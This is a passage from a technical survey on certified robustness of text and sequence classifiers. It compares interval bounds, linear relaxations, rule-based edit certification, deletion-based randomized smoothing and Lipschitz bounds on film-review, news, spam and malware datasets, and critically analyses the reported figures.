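Two papers from 2019 applied interval bounds to substitutions in text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues) covered LSTMs, and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues) covered convolutional networks. Both also used the bounds in training, adjusting the weights to reduce the worst error the bounds allow along with the ordinary error. Training starts with small boxes and enlarges them gradually.

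The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the network labels correctly and for which it has a certificate. Without the first condition, a network that gave every text the same label would score 100%. Certified accuracy can't exceed the share of texts on which the network is correct for every permitted variant, and that share can't exceed its accuracy under any one attack. When the perturbation set is small enough to try every variant, researchers can compute that share exactly and measure how far certified accuracy falls below it.

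Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, made this comparison on long film reviews. They trained bidirectional LSTMs in three ways and let the attacker replace up to two words with synonyms. ASCC is a form of adversarial training, without certificates, that searches the region spanned by the embeddings of a word's synonyms. ARC is their own method. The figures are in per cent:

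| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Correct on every variant | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 76.8 | 68.3 | 64.8 |
| ASCC | 82.8 | 80.8 | 0.0 |
| ARC | 86.3 | 78.2 | 71.0 |

The ASCC network was the most robust of the three, but the bounds could not certify it on any review. A network's certified accuracy depends both on how robust it is and on how well its weights suit the method of proof. The comparison with Jia and colleagues is also uneven, because their training covers replacing every word at once, while ARC's covers exactly the two replacements in the test.

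Zhang and colleagues also quote results for Huang and colleagues' convolutional network on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, with up to three synonyms. The network classified every variant correctly for 76.5% of the sentences, but the bounds certified only 44.5%, so they failed to certify about four in ten of the sentences on which it was robust. For an LSTM trained with ARC, the two figures were 77.9% and 73.3%.

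### Lines instead of boxes

Tighter bounds keep track of how each number depends on the input. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) did this for recurrent networks in *POPQORN*. Their method first finds the range of every unit's input and encloses the curve of tanh, over that range, between two straight lines. It then works backwards from a score. To find an upper limit, it replaces each tanh with its upper line if the score rises with that unit and with its lower line if the score falls. It repeats this for each earlier step until only the inputs remain:

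$$\text{score}\le C+\sum_t a_t\cdot x_t .$$

The numbers $C$ and $a_t$ come from the weights and the lines. If each input $x_t$ may move by at most $\varepsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm, the right side is largest at

$$C+\sum_t\big(a_t\cdot x_t^{0}+\varepsilon\,\|a_t\|_q\big),\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

where $x_t^0$ is the original input. For $L_2$, $q$ is also 2. The program adds up all the effects of an input before it looks for the worst case, so opposite effects can cancel.

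This nearly solves the problem with the two equal units. Between −0.5 and 0.5, $\tanh(x)$ stays within 0.014 of the line $0.924x$. Subtracting one unit from the other cancels the line and leaves only the two errors, so the bound on the difference shrinks from [−0.92, 0.92] to [−0.028, 0.028].

POPQORN takes much more computing time than the box method of Zhang and colleagues, who compared the two on 100 short sentences with up to three synonym replacements. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence and the boxes took 0.17 seconds. Because POPQORN handles only norm balls, Zhang and colleagues gave it a ball wide enough to include the synonyms. On a normally trained network, POPQORN certified 28% of the sentences and the boxes 5%, even though the ball also contains points that are not synonyms. On a network trained with the boxes, the boxes certified 67% and POPQORN 22%, but POPQORN crashed on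 another 45%, so its score there is weak evidence of how tight its bounds are.

Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, used zonotopes, which describe each number as a centre plus a sum of shared error terms:

$$z=\alpha_0+\sum_i\alpha_i\epsilon_i,\qquad -1\le\epsilon_i\le1.$$

If $x=0.5\,\epsilon_1$, the two equal units become $0.462\,\epsilon_1+0.014\,\epsilon_2$ and $0.462\,\epsilon_1+0.014\,\epsilon_3$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared term in $\epsilon_1$, as the line did above. On a small tanh network reading handwritten digits as sequences, Cert-RNN certified a radius 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's on average. On an LSTM, Cert-RNN took 2.66 minutes and POPQORN took 46.78. Du and colleagues attribute the larger radius to POPQORN's use of interval arithmetic, which loses the connections between numbers. This can only be part of the reason, because POPQORN's backward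 pass keeps many of those connections. A better choice of lines probably contributes too. Ryou and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, also enclose each operation between planes, using gradients to choose planes that suit the particular claim being proved.

Du and colleagues applied Cert-RNN to film reviews, abusive comments and malicious web addresses, but they define an attacker who adds a little noise to the embeddings rather than editing the string. Such a certificate may cover no other string. In the three-word vocabulary used earlier, the $L_\infty$ distance from "good" is 0.2 for "fine" and 0.7 for "bad". A certified radius of 0.1 around "good" contains no other word, while a radius of 0.7 would require the network to classify "good" and "bad" the same way.

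### Splitting a range where the lines fit badly

When linear bounds fail, a program can divide the problem into smaller cases and try again. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, split the range of one hidden unit at a time. The benefit is clearest for ReLU, an alternative to tanh that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Its graph bends at zero, so if a unit's input ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, no single line fits the graph. Lin and Hong enclose the graph between two lines of slope $u/(u-l)$, which are $-lu/(u-l)$ apart vertically. For a range from −0.04 to 0.09, this gap is 0.028.

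Splitting the range at zero removes the gap for ReLU, because ReLU is a straight line on each side. The program then computes the bounds for both cases and certifies the input only if both succeed. For tanh, splitting only narrows the gap, from 0.028 to 0.014 in the example with the range from −0.5 to 0.5.

Each split can double the number of cases, so ten splits could produce 1,024 cases. Lin and Hong therefore estimate how much each hidden unit contributes to the score and consider only the five most influential units whose ranges cross zero. They split the earliest of these first, because an error made early passes through more steps, and allow at most 31 splits.

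To test the method, they enlarged the permitted change by 0.001 at a time until the linear bounds first failed, and then tried splitting at that radius. A recovered sample is one that splitting certified. For recordings of pen strokes, they used eight networks and 50 samples for each:

| Number of steps | Samples on which linear bounds failed | Recovered by splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 400 | 119 |
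| 35 | 400 | 78 |
| 40 | 400 | 66 |
| 45 | 400 | 57 |

Images fed in as sequences showed the same trend. For networks with up to 64 hidden units, splitting recovered 63% of the failures at 8 steps and 26% at 32. Lin and Hong explain that error accumulates with more steps, so a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of it. LSTMs add more error at every gate. In the LSTM test, splitting recovered 42 of 200 samples at seven steps, the longest length tested.

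A recovery may also be a small gain, since it proves robustness at only one radius, 0.001 above the last one the linear bounds certified. Lin and Hong did not check whether the network's original answers were correct, so their certificates show only that an answer stays the same. The inputs were images and pen strokes, which an attacker could change by a small $L_2$ distance at every step. The results do not certify robustness to string edits, though the same splitting could tighten linear bounds for synonyms.

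### Insertions and deletions as small programs

Boxes at fixed positions work for substitutions but not for insertions or deletions, which shift every later word. Boxes also can't limit the number of edits. If the attacker may change at most one 1 in 0101000 to a 0, giving both 1s the box [0, 1] also allows 0000000. The toy network therefore gets no certificate, even though any single change leaves a 1 in the string.

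Zhang and colleagues solve both problems by keeping separate bounds for each number of edits used so far. For the toy network, the states are:

| Symbol in the original string | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change so far | 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Exactly one change so far | none | 0 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

At the fourth symbol, the lower row combines two strings. If the attacker has already changed the first 1, the state is 0 and the network reads a 1. If not, the state is 0.995 and the attacker changes the second 1. Both cases give a state of about 0.995. Every final state is above 0.5, and this certifies the network as robust.

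The general method, ARC, lets the user write each kind of edit as a small program with two parts. The first selects the pieces of text the edit applies to, and the second lists the possible replacements. The user also limits how often each edit may occur. For example, one edit might delete "to" or "the", and another might replace "movie" with "film" or "movies", each at most once. An edit can also insert text by duplicating a word, which replaces one word with two.

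Let $S$ state how many times the attacker has used each edit. Write $H^S_{i,j}$ for the set of hidden states that the network can reach after reading $i$ words of an edited text made from the first $j$ words of the original with exactly those edits. Suppose edit $k$ replaces $s_k$ words with $t_k$ words, $R_k$ gives the permitted replacements (none if the edit does not apply), and $F_z(h)$ is the state after reading $z$ from state $h$. Then

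$$H^S_{i,j}=\{F_{x_j}(h):h\in H^S_{i-1,j-1}\}\;\cup\;\bigcup_k\{F_z(h): z\in R_k(x_{j-s_k+1}\dots x_j),\; h\in H^{S-k}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\},$$

where $S-k$ means one use fewer of edit $k$. The first part leaves the word $x_j$ alone. The second finishes with an edit, so it starts from the states that the network could reach before that edit. The recursion resembles the table for edit distance, but each entry is a set of hidden states instead of a number.

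Under the two rules above, if the attacker has deleted one of the first two words of "to the movie", the network has read either "the" or "to", so $H_{1,2}$ for one deletion contains two states. From each state, the network may next read "movie", "film" or "movies". Texts with the same beginning share its states, so the program computes those states only once.

The sets would still grow quickly, so ARC replaces each one with the smallest box that contains it. It also encloses the possible replacements in a box. Joining the ranges [1, 2] and [10, 12] gives [1, 12], which includes values that no text produces, but each entry then needs only one box. The number of boxes grows in proportion to the length of the text. Allowing up to two duplications and two synonym substitutions gives nine combinations of counts, so a 71-word text needs at most 639 boxes after the start. With eight synonyms per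 word, the same rules allow up to about 386 million texts.

For a bidirectional LSTM, the program applies the same recursion to the reversed text with reversed rules. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary LSTMs on SST-2 in several ways and measured them under combinations of edits. The attack column gives accuracy when the network had to be right on the original and on the five texts that HotFlip ranked as most damaging. All figures are in per cent:

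| Permitted edits | Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Under HotFlip | Correct on every variant | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 2 stop words, replace 2 words | Normal | 84.6 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| | HotFlip | 84.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| | ARC | 82.5 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Duplicate 2 words, replace 2 words | Normal | 84.6 | 64.0 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
| | HotFlip | 82.5 | 75.9 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
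| | ARC | 80.2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 |

ARC's biggest advantage is what it can prove. With duplications allowed, the network trained on HotFlip examples was correct on every variant for 62.0% of the sentences, two points fewer than ARC's, but it got no certificates. Under the attack, the HotFlip-trained network scored higher than the ARC network, 75.9% to 70.0%, but trying every variant reversed the order. A network trained against one attack can resist that attack and still fail on texts that the attack doesn't find.

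The bounds loosen as the attacker gets more edits. Zhang and colleagues varied both limits together for the network they had trained for two duplications and two synonyms. With one of each allowed, the network was correct on every variant for 67.3% of the sentences and had certificates for 63.7%. With three of each, the figures were 61.9% and 49.5%, so the gap grew from 3.6 to 12.4 points. With five of each, the largest perturbation set had about $10^{10}$ texts, too many to try, and 41.7% of the sentences still had a certificate. Certifying the whole test set took less than four minutes on average.

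### Limiting the slope of the network

A third approach bounds how strongly the output can respond to its input. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* calls these limits growth bound matrices. The entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the slope of output $i$ with respect to input number $j$, in either direction and anywhere in the permitted region. If the input changes by $\delta$, then

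$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\le\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| .$$

Training penalizes the sum of all the entries of $M$. With this penalty, one pass through the training data took 25 seconds for a bidirectional LSTM, compared with almost five minutes when training on interval bounds.

For an LSTM, the formula covers one step and treats the previous state as part of the input. Bounding the effect of an earlier word therefore requires multiplying the bounds for all the steps in between, and the product can be very loose. In the toy network, the slope is at most 3 with respect to both the symbol and the old state, so the bound implies that changing the second 1 in 0101000 could move the final state by as much as $3\times3^3=81$. The true change is tiny, and the box method certified this case easily because its boxes contained only states near 1, where tanh is almost flat.

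The 84.3% that the paper calls "certified robust accuracy" on long film reviews is the accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches for damaging combinations of synonyms, not the share of reviews with a proof. Minimising the slopes may well make attacks harder, and accuracy under two other attacks was also high, at 76.8% and 77.8%. But a stronger attack could lower all three figures, whereas no attack using the same edits can lower accuracy below a certified value.

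Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on the curvature, which is how fast the slopes change. Write $T_{ijk}$ for the limit on the second derivative of output $i$ with respect to inputs $j$ and $k$. Their bound is

$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\le\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

This formula can't be tighter than the previous one, although Bouri and colleagues describe the resulting certificates as tighter. It has the same first sum and adds a second that is never negative. A curvature term would help if the first sum used the actual slopes at $x$, which may be much smaller than the largest slopes anywhere in the region. For LSTMs, Bouri and colleagues compute the curvature limits only for the last step in each direction.

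Their experiments seem to show a large gain over growth bound matrices alone, but the two sets of figures appear to count different things. Bouri and colleagues attack only texts that the network labelled correctly beforehand. The older figures, which they reprint, seem to count all texts. Multiplying the new figures by the accuracy on unaltered text makes them roughly comparable. For the bidirectional LSTM under PSO, in per cent:

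| Data | Method | Accuracy on unaltered text | Published accuracy under attack | Estimated share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Growth bound matrix | 89.6 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Film reviews | With curvature limits | 88.4 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| Question topics | Growth bound matrix | 73.0 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Question topics | With curvature limits | 66.4 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

By this estimate, the curvature limits made the networks worse on both datasets. The limits may still make correct answers more stable, but the network lost almost seven points of ordinary accuracy on the question-topic dataset.

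### The edits that a certificate covers

A certificate proves that the network gives the same answer on every text the stated rules allow, but the rules may allow edits that change the meaning. For instance, the duplication rule lets an attacker double any word, which can turn "the film is not good" into "the film is not not good". Many readers would take the second sentence as mild praise, so a network certified to give both sentences a negative answer would be wrong about the second.

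The synonym rules carry the same risk. The growth-bound papers take each word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding as its synonyms, and Chiang and Lee found few true synonyms in lists of this kind. A longer list extends the certificate to more texts, but also makes it more likely that some of them should have a different label.

An attacker can also use substitutions that are not on the list. A certificate for a word's eight nearest neighbours does not cover a misspelling or the ninth-nearest word. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* makes the related objection that most certified defences unrealistically assume access to the attacker's synonyms.

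Zhang and colleagues also wrote a narrower set of rules after looking at common phrases in film reviews. The attacker may exchange "this is" for "it's" or "the movie" for "this film", shorten "one of the most" to "the most", and double an exclamation mark or a question mark. Each of these four kinds of edit may occur once, along with up to two synonym substitutions from the usual list. An LSTM trained for these rules classified every variant correctly for 77.1% of the sentences and was certified robust for 74.2%. The phrase rules are easier to justify than a rule that lets the attacker double any word, but they suit only film reviews, and the synonyms still need checking.

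## Certificates for a bounded number of insertions, deletions and substitutions

A list of permitted replacements leaves out most of the edits an attacker could make. A certificate for an edit ball covers every string that can be made from the input with at most $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions, at any position. There are too many such strings to check one by one. In a computer file, where each symbol is one of 256 byte values, a limit of 128 edits allows more than $10^{308}$ altered files. Researchers avoid checking them all either by taking a vote over randomly shortened copies of the input or by proving how much a single edit can change the classifier's scores.

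### A vote over shortened copies

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, build a new classifier around an existing one. (The first author is Zhuoqun Huang, not the Huang of the interval bounds for convolutional networks.) The new classifier works like this:

1. Copy the input and delete each symbol of the copy with probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Run the existing classifier on what remains.
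3. Repeat this many times and output the most frequent answer.

The general technique, randomized smoothing, comes from work on images, where researchers add random noise to the pixels instead of deleting anything.

Deletion can make an accurate classifier fail. With $p = 0.9$, the only 1 in 0001000 remains in one copy out of ten, so the toy network rejects 90% of the copies and the vote gives the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues therefore train the existing classifier on shortened strings. Even then, the vote can be accurate only if fragments of a string usually reveal its label.

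### Why deletion alone is enough

Suppose the attacker replaces $r$ symbols. The random deletions remove all $r$ of the original symbols with probability $p^r$, and they remove all $r$ replacements from the altered string with the same probability. The rest of the two strings is identical, so when these deletions occur, both strings produce the same copies equally often, and the classifier gives those copies the same answers.

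Let $\mu$ be the share of the original's copies that get the winning label. A share $1-p^r$ of the copies keep at least one of the replaced symbols, and in the worst case all of these have the winning label. That leaves at least $\mu-(1-p^r)$ for copies that have lost all $r$ symbols and still get the winning label. The altered string produces these too, so its own share for that label is at least

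$$\mu-1+p^r.$$

With two labels, the answer cannot change while this bound is above one half. For $\mu=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, the bound after five edits is $0.95-1+0.590=0.540$, so the string is certified against five edits. After six edits it is 0.481, which is too low for a certificate.

Insertions and deletions need one more idea, the longest common subsequence. A subsequence is what remains of a string after deleting some symbols and keeping the others in order, and 0101 and 1010 have 101 in common. Let $a$ be the number of symbols in the original outside the longest common subsequence, and $b$ the number in the altered string. If the random deletions remove all of these, both strings are again reduced to the same thing. This happens with probability $p^a$ in one and $p^b$ in the other, so the matching copies are $p^{b-a}$ times as likely in the altered string, and its share for the winning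 label is at least

$$p^{\,b-a}\,(\mu-1+p^{\,a}).$$

For 0101 and 1010, both $a$ and $b$ are 1, and the bound is 0.85. Comparing the strings position by position gives four substitutions and a bound of only 0.606.

An insertion by the attacker adds 1 to $b$, a deletion adds 1 to $a$, and a substitution adds 1 to both. The bound falls as either number grows, so $r$ substitutions are the worst case, and $\mu-1+p^r$ holds for any mixture of $r$ edits. Attackers who can make only one kind of edit may face a larger radius. For $\mu=0.95$ and $p=0.9$:

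| The attacker may | Lower bound on the share | Largest certified $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| only insert | $\mu p^r$ | 6 |
| only delete | $1-(1-\mu)/p^r$ | 21 |
| only substitute | $\mu-1+p^r$ | 5 |
| do all three | $\mu-1+p^r$ | 5 |

(The table of radii in *RS-Del* has insertions and deletions the other way round, because it counts the edits that turn the altered string back into the original.)

A string of $n$ symbols has $2^n$ patterns of deletion, too many to compute $\mu$ exactly. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 random copies to choose the label and 4,000 more to estimate a lower bound on $\mu$ with 95% confidence. Each certificate is therefore wrong with probability at most 5%. The certificate also applies to the exact vote over all deletion patterns, while a user sees only a sample of that vote. In the example, the certified label may win by only 54% to 46% on a string five edits away,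 and a sample of 1,000 copies would then give the wrong label about once in 200 times.

The value of $p$ limits the radius $r$, however confident the classifier is. Even if every copy gets the same label, $p^r$ must stay above one half. This allows six edits at $p=0.9$ and 138 at $p=0.995$, so larger radii require deleting almost all of the string.

### Malware with 199 of 200 bytes missing

Huang and colleagues tested random deletion on MalConv, a convolutional network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and labels it malicious or benign. Their main dataset combines malicious files from a public collection with benign files from a Windows machine where they had installed over 300 software packages.

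| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy (%) | Median certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | |
| 90% | 97.1 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7 | 688 |

With about 99.5% of the bytes deleted from each copy, the detector correctly labelled 91% of the test files with a certificate for at least 128 edits. Such a certificate requires more than 97% of these copies to agree. Huang and colleagues suspect that the files are easy to tell apart, perhaps by their size or by how often each byte occurs, which deletion hardly changes. If so, the result is a poor guide to tasks in which the order of the symbols matters.

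Deletion reduced accuracy more on a second dataset of files that users had submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% with a median radius of 22 bytes, and to 86.9% with a median radius of 68 bytes. The text of *RS-Del* reports a loss of at most 7% on these files, but its table shows a loss of 12 points at the higher deletion rate.

A radius of 128 bytes exceeds the typical size of two published attacks that edit file headers. Other attacks change tens of kilobytes or megabytes, far more than any of these certificates covers. The vote still helped against some of them. In tests of six attacks with no limit on edits, attackers fooled the smoothed detector less often than the other detectors in four of the six.

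Huang and colleagues also tried lowering the voting threshold from one half to 5%, so that a file was called malicious if at least 5% of its copies were classified as malicious. They readjusted MalConv to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 bytes for benign ones, while the share of malware that the detector missed hardly changed. This trade-off suits malware detection because attackers rarely want a harmless program to look dangerous.

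### From bytes to words

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the proof to more than two labels and applied it to text, deleting whole words. If $\mu'$ is the share of the runner-up label, the certified radius is the largest whole number $r$ with $p^r\ge(2+\mu'-\mu)/2$. They used RoBERTa as the existing classifier. The last column below gives the radius that unanimous copies would reach at the same deletion rate:

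| Data | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without deletion (%) | Accuracy with deletion (%) | Median radius (words) | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 | 6 |
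| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 | 13 |

The film reviews and spam messages have about the same length and the same deletion rate, but very different radii. A radius of six means at least 97% of the copies agree, while a radius of two means only about 69% to 77% do. Deletion also reduces accuracy most on film reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment may depend on single words such as "not", which each copy has a 90% chance of losing. Spam messages presumably contain signs of spam in many places, so a copy is likely to keep some of them.

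They also measured accuracy under TextFooler, the synonym attack. On a sample of film reviews, it reduced ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy from 94.8% to 8.0%, but the smoothed version's only from 87.9% to 54.0%. The smoothed version did far better than one would expect from the radius of two, since most attacks don't find the worst edits.

Smoothing by deletion did less well against attacks that insert words, even though its certificates cover insertions. Under one of these attacks, accuracy on film reviews was 71.1%, compared with 81.9% for RanMASK, an earlier method that hides words instead of deleting them and has certificates only for substitutions. The test was uneven, because Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. Deletion makes the classifier about three times as fast as RanMASK, so attackers could try more edits in that time.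 On news topics, a second insertion attack ran the deletion classifier 8,891 times per text and RanMASK 4,253 times. On SatNews, this attack always ran out of time against both methods, so the 93.2% accuracy reported there does not measure robustness to it.

A single deletion rate suits neither short nor long texts. At 90%, a text of 40 words keeps four and one of 1,000 words keeps a hundred, which may be more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate depend on the number of words $n$:

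$$p(n)=\max\big(p_0,\;1-k/n\big).$$

The value of $k$ is chosen so that a text of average length gets the basic rate $p_0$. With an average of 230 words and $p_0=0.9$, $k$ is 23. A text of 460 words then has a rate of 95%, and texts shorter than average stay at 90%. A fixed rate of 95% would allow up to 13 edits, compared with 6 at a fixed rate of 90%.

The proof becomes harder because an insertion now changes the deletion rate as well as the text. Matching copies of the two texts differ in probability by a constant factor when the rate is fixed, but when it varies, the factor depends on how many words a copy keeps. Huang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the copies with the winning label are those that the altered text produces least often. They then test every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that totals one edit, then two, and so on, until some combination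 could change the answer.

The experiments tested RoBERTa on restaurant and business reviews with five possible ratings, film reviews, spam and unreliable news. The mean certified radius was on average more than 50% larger than with the fixed rate or RanMASK, and accuracy on unaltered text was at most two points lower. The median number of texts that a certificate covers grew by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, which corresponds to only about five more words of radius. In the spam results of *CERT-ED*, a radius of six words covered about $10^{39}$ texts, so each further word multiplies the number by a few million.

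### Limiting what one edit can do to the scores

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute a Lipschitz constant for edit distance, a number $G$ such that one edit changes the lead of one label's score over another's by at most $G$. If the correct label leads by 2.5 and $G$ is 1, two edits cannot change the answer. Because the method uses no random copies or vote, the network reads the string only once and the certificate holds with certainty.

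They obtain $G$ by multiplying one factor per layer, using ERP distance to measure how far apart two sequences of vectors are inside the network. The embedding layer's factor is the largest norm of any embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger, because an insertion adds one vector and a substitution replaces one with another. For the three-word vocabulary used earlier, with the largest absolute entry as the norm, the factor is 0.9, the distance from "fine" at (0.7, 0.5) to "bad" at (0.6, −0.4).

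A convolutional layer slides a window of $q$ symbols along the string, so each symbol affects at most $q$ outputs. The layer's factor is the sum of the norms of the $q$ matrices in the window. The network then adds up the vectors at all positions, so the shift that an insertion causes does not affect the sum. If the convolution has factor 2 and the output layer has factor 1, then $G=0.9\times2\times1=1.8$, and a lead of 4 certifies two edits.

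Ordinary training makes $G$ far too large. On single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), one network had 87.2% accuracy and a $G$ of 129, and no sentence got a certificate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide the output of every layer by its factor during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. In the same comparison, this lowered accuracy to 66.6%, where always giving the same answer would have scored about 56%, and 7.2% of the sentences got a certificate for one edit.

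Their main tests used networks with one convolutional layer that read single characters. They tried three norms, and the table shows the one with the most certificates for one edit on each dataset. All figures are in per cent, and those for fake news come from only 50 texts:

| Data | Accuracy | Correct on every one-edit variant | Certified for one edit | Accuracy under a two-edit attack | Certified for two edits |
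|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| Film reviews | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |

Except on fake news, the Lipschitz certificate misses much of the networks' robustness, because it multiplies the worst case of each layer even when no single edit produces all of them together. Interval bounds certified 61.5% of the film reviews for one edit, more than the Lipschitz certificate did, but they required running part of the network on every variant and took as long as testing all the variants. The Lipschitz certificate takes between 0.001 and 0.02 seconds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than these alternatives, but the times they report differ by factors of about 900 to 165,000, or three to five orders of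 magnitude.

Longer texts were easier to certify. The certified news items averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the others. Abad Rocamora and colleagues think this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The architecture may also contribute, since a longer text has more positions that can add to a label's lead, while the same $G$ bounds the effect of one edit.

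In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues object that the Lipschitz method gives much lower accuracy and weaker guarantees than random deletion. The Lipschitz method counts edits in characters and random deletion counts them in words, so they can only be compared roughly. Editing one character changes at most two words, even if the edit removes a space and joins them, so a radius of two words covers every single-character edit. At least half of the news items had that radius in *CERT-ED*, while the Lipschitz method certified 38.8%. Much of the difference probably comes from *CERT-ED*'s use of RoBERTa, which is far larger than the Lipschitz method's one-layer network and has learned from a huge amount of text. Random deletion also needs thousands of runs per text.

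### How far the guarantees reach recurrent networks

Random deletion uses only the classifier's outputs, so its proof applies to an LSTM as well as to MalConv or RoBERTa. A recurrent network also suits the method in practice because it can process strings of any length, in time proportional to the length. Processing 5,000 copies at 90% deletion therefore takes about as long as processing the full string 500 times. Deletion might also help a network that loses information over many steps, because a symbol 500 steps from the end of the full string is only about 50 steps from the end of a typical copy.

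The size of the certificates would depend on $\mu$, which depends on how well the network handles fragments. The experiments in *RS-Del*, *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* used a convolutional network and a transformer, so they don't show how large the certificates would be for a recurrent network. This could be tested on the log of system calls discussed earlier. Huang and colleagues point out that a program with missing bytes usually won't run, so their method can't delete parts of a program and then observe its behaviour. It could instead delete entries from an existing log, and they suggest detectors that read such call sequences as a future application.

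For LSTMs, the method of Zhang and colleagues can certify robustness to insertions and deletions that the user has listed as rules. Its certificates hold with certainty, but *RS-Del* notes that the method is practical only for small sets of rules. Random deletion needs no such list, but it requires running the network many times, and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

The Lipschitz proof does not apply as directly to recurrent networks. A symbol affects at most $q$ outputs of a convolutional layer, but it can affect every later state of a recurrent network. Contraction can keep that effect small. One example is a network whose hidden state is a single number, $h_t=0.9\,h_{t-1}+0.1\,u_t$, where $u_t$ is 1 for the symbol 1 and −1 for the symbol 0. The state starts at 0, and the network accepts if the last state is positive. The state always lies between −1 and 1, so one insertion,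 deletion or substitution changes it by at most 0.2, and the symbols after the edit shrink the difference. After thirty 1s the state is 0.958, so the network is certified to accept after up to four edits of any kind.

This network keeps only a running average of recent symbols. In an LSTM that must remember early symbols, the effect of an edit may not shrink at all, so a useful constant would have to account for which edits the network is supposed to remember.

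### Balls that contain other labels

As with the formal languages, an edit ball around a text can contain strings with a different correct label. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from "He hates cat". In sentiment classification, a model that labels the first sentence correctly and is certified there at radius one must mislabel the second. Certified accuracy does not count this error, because it is computed using only the original sentence's label.

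They reply that, for malware, a ball that includes too many files only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. This is reasonable for malicious files, because a detector does little harm by flagging a virus that an edit has disabled. But it fails for benign files. Changing the web address from which a harmless program downloads its updates can turn it into malware, and may take only a few dozen bytes. A certificate that covers this edit guarantees that the detector will miss it. Lowering the vote's threshold to 5% reduces this danger by cutting the median radius for benign files to 10 bytes.

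Restricting the kind of edit also helps only partly. An attacker limited to insertions cannot turn "likes" into "hates" but can still add "not", and one limited to deletions can remove an existing "not". A smaller radius excludes more strings whose correct label has changed, but even a radius of one includes "He hates cat". In the Tomita language that requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, any one edit to an accepted string changes the correct label, because it makes at least one count odd.

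Random deletion can't give a correct certificate in that language, and it can hardly give a correct answer either. Suppose one substitution changes the correct label and the vote is right on both strings. The original label's share of the vote on the altered string is then at most one half, so $\mu-1+p$ can be at most 0.5, and $\mu$ at most $1.5-p$. At $p=0.9$, no more than 60% of the copies can agree on the right answer. At $p=0.995$, the limit is 50.5%, which is too close to a tie to distinguish reliably with 1,000 copies. This holds for any classifier inside the vote, including a recurrent network that classifies every complete string correctly.

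Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *CERT-ED* that a few edits can change the meaning of a text, so a small certified radius can be a sign of correct behaviour. They note that sentiment may depend on one adjective, while signs of fake news are usually spread over the whole article. The median radius of two words for film reviews may reflect this sensitivity as much as any weakness of the classifier. In *AdaptDel* they call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A limit of six words may be a tolerable surrogate for a long spam message, but it allows a three-word review to be changed into any other review of the same length.
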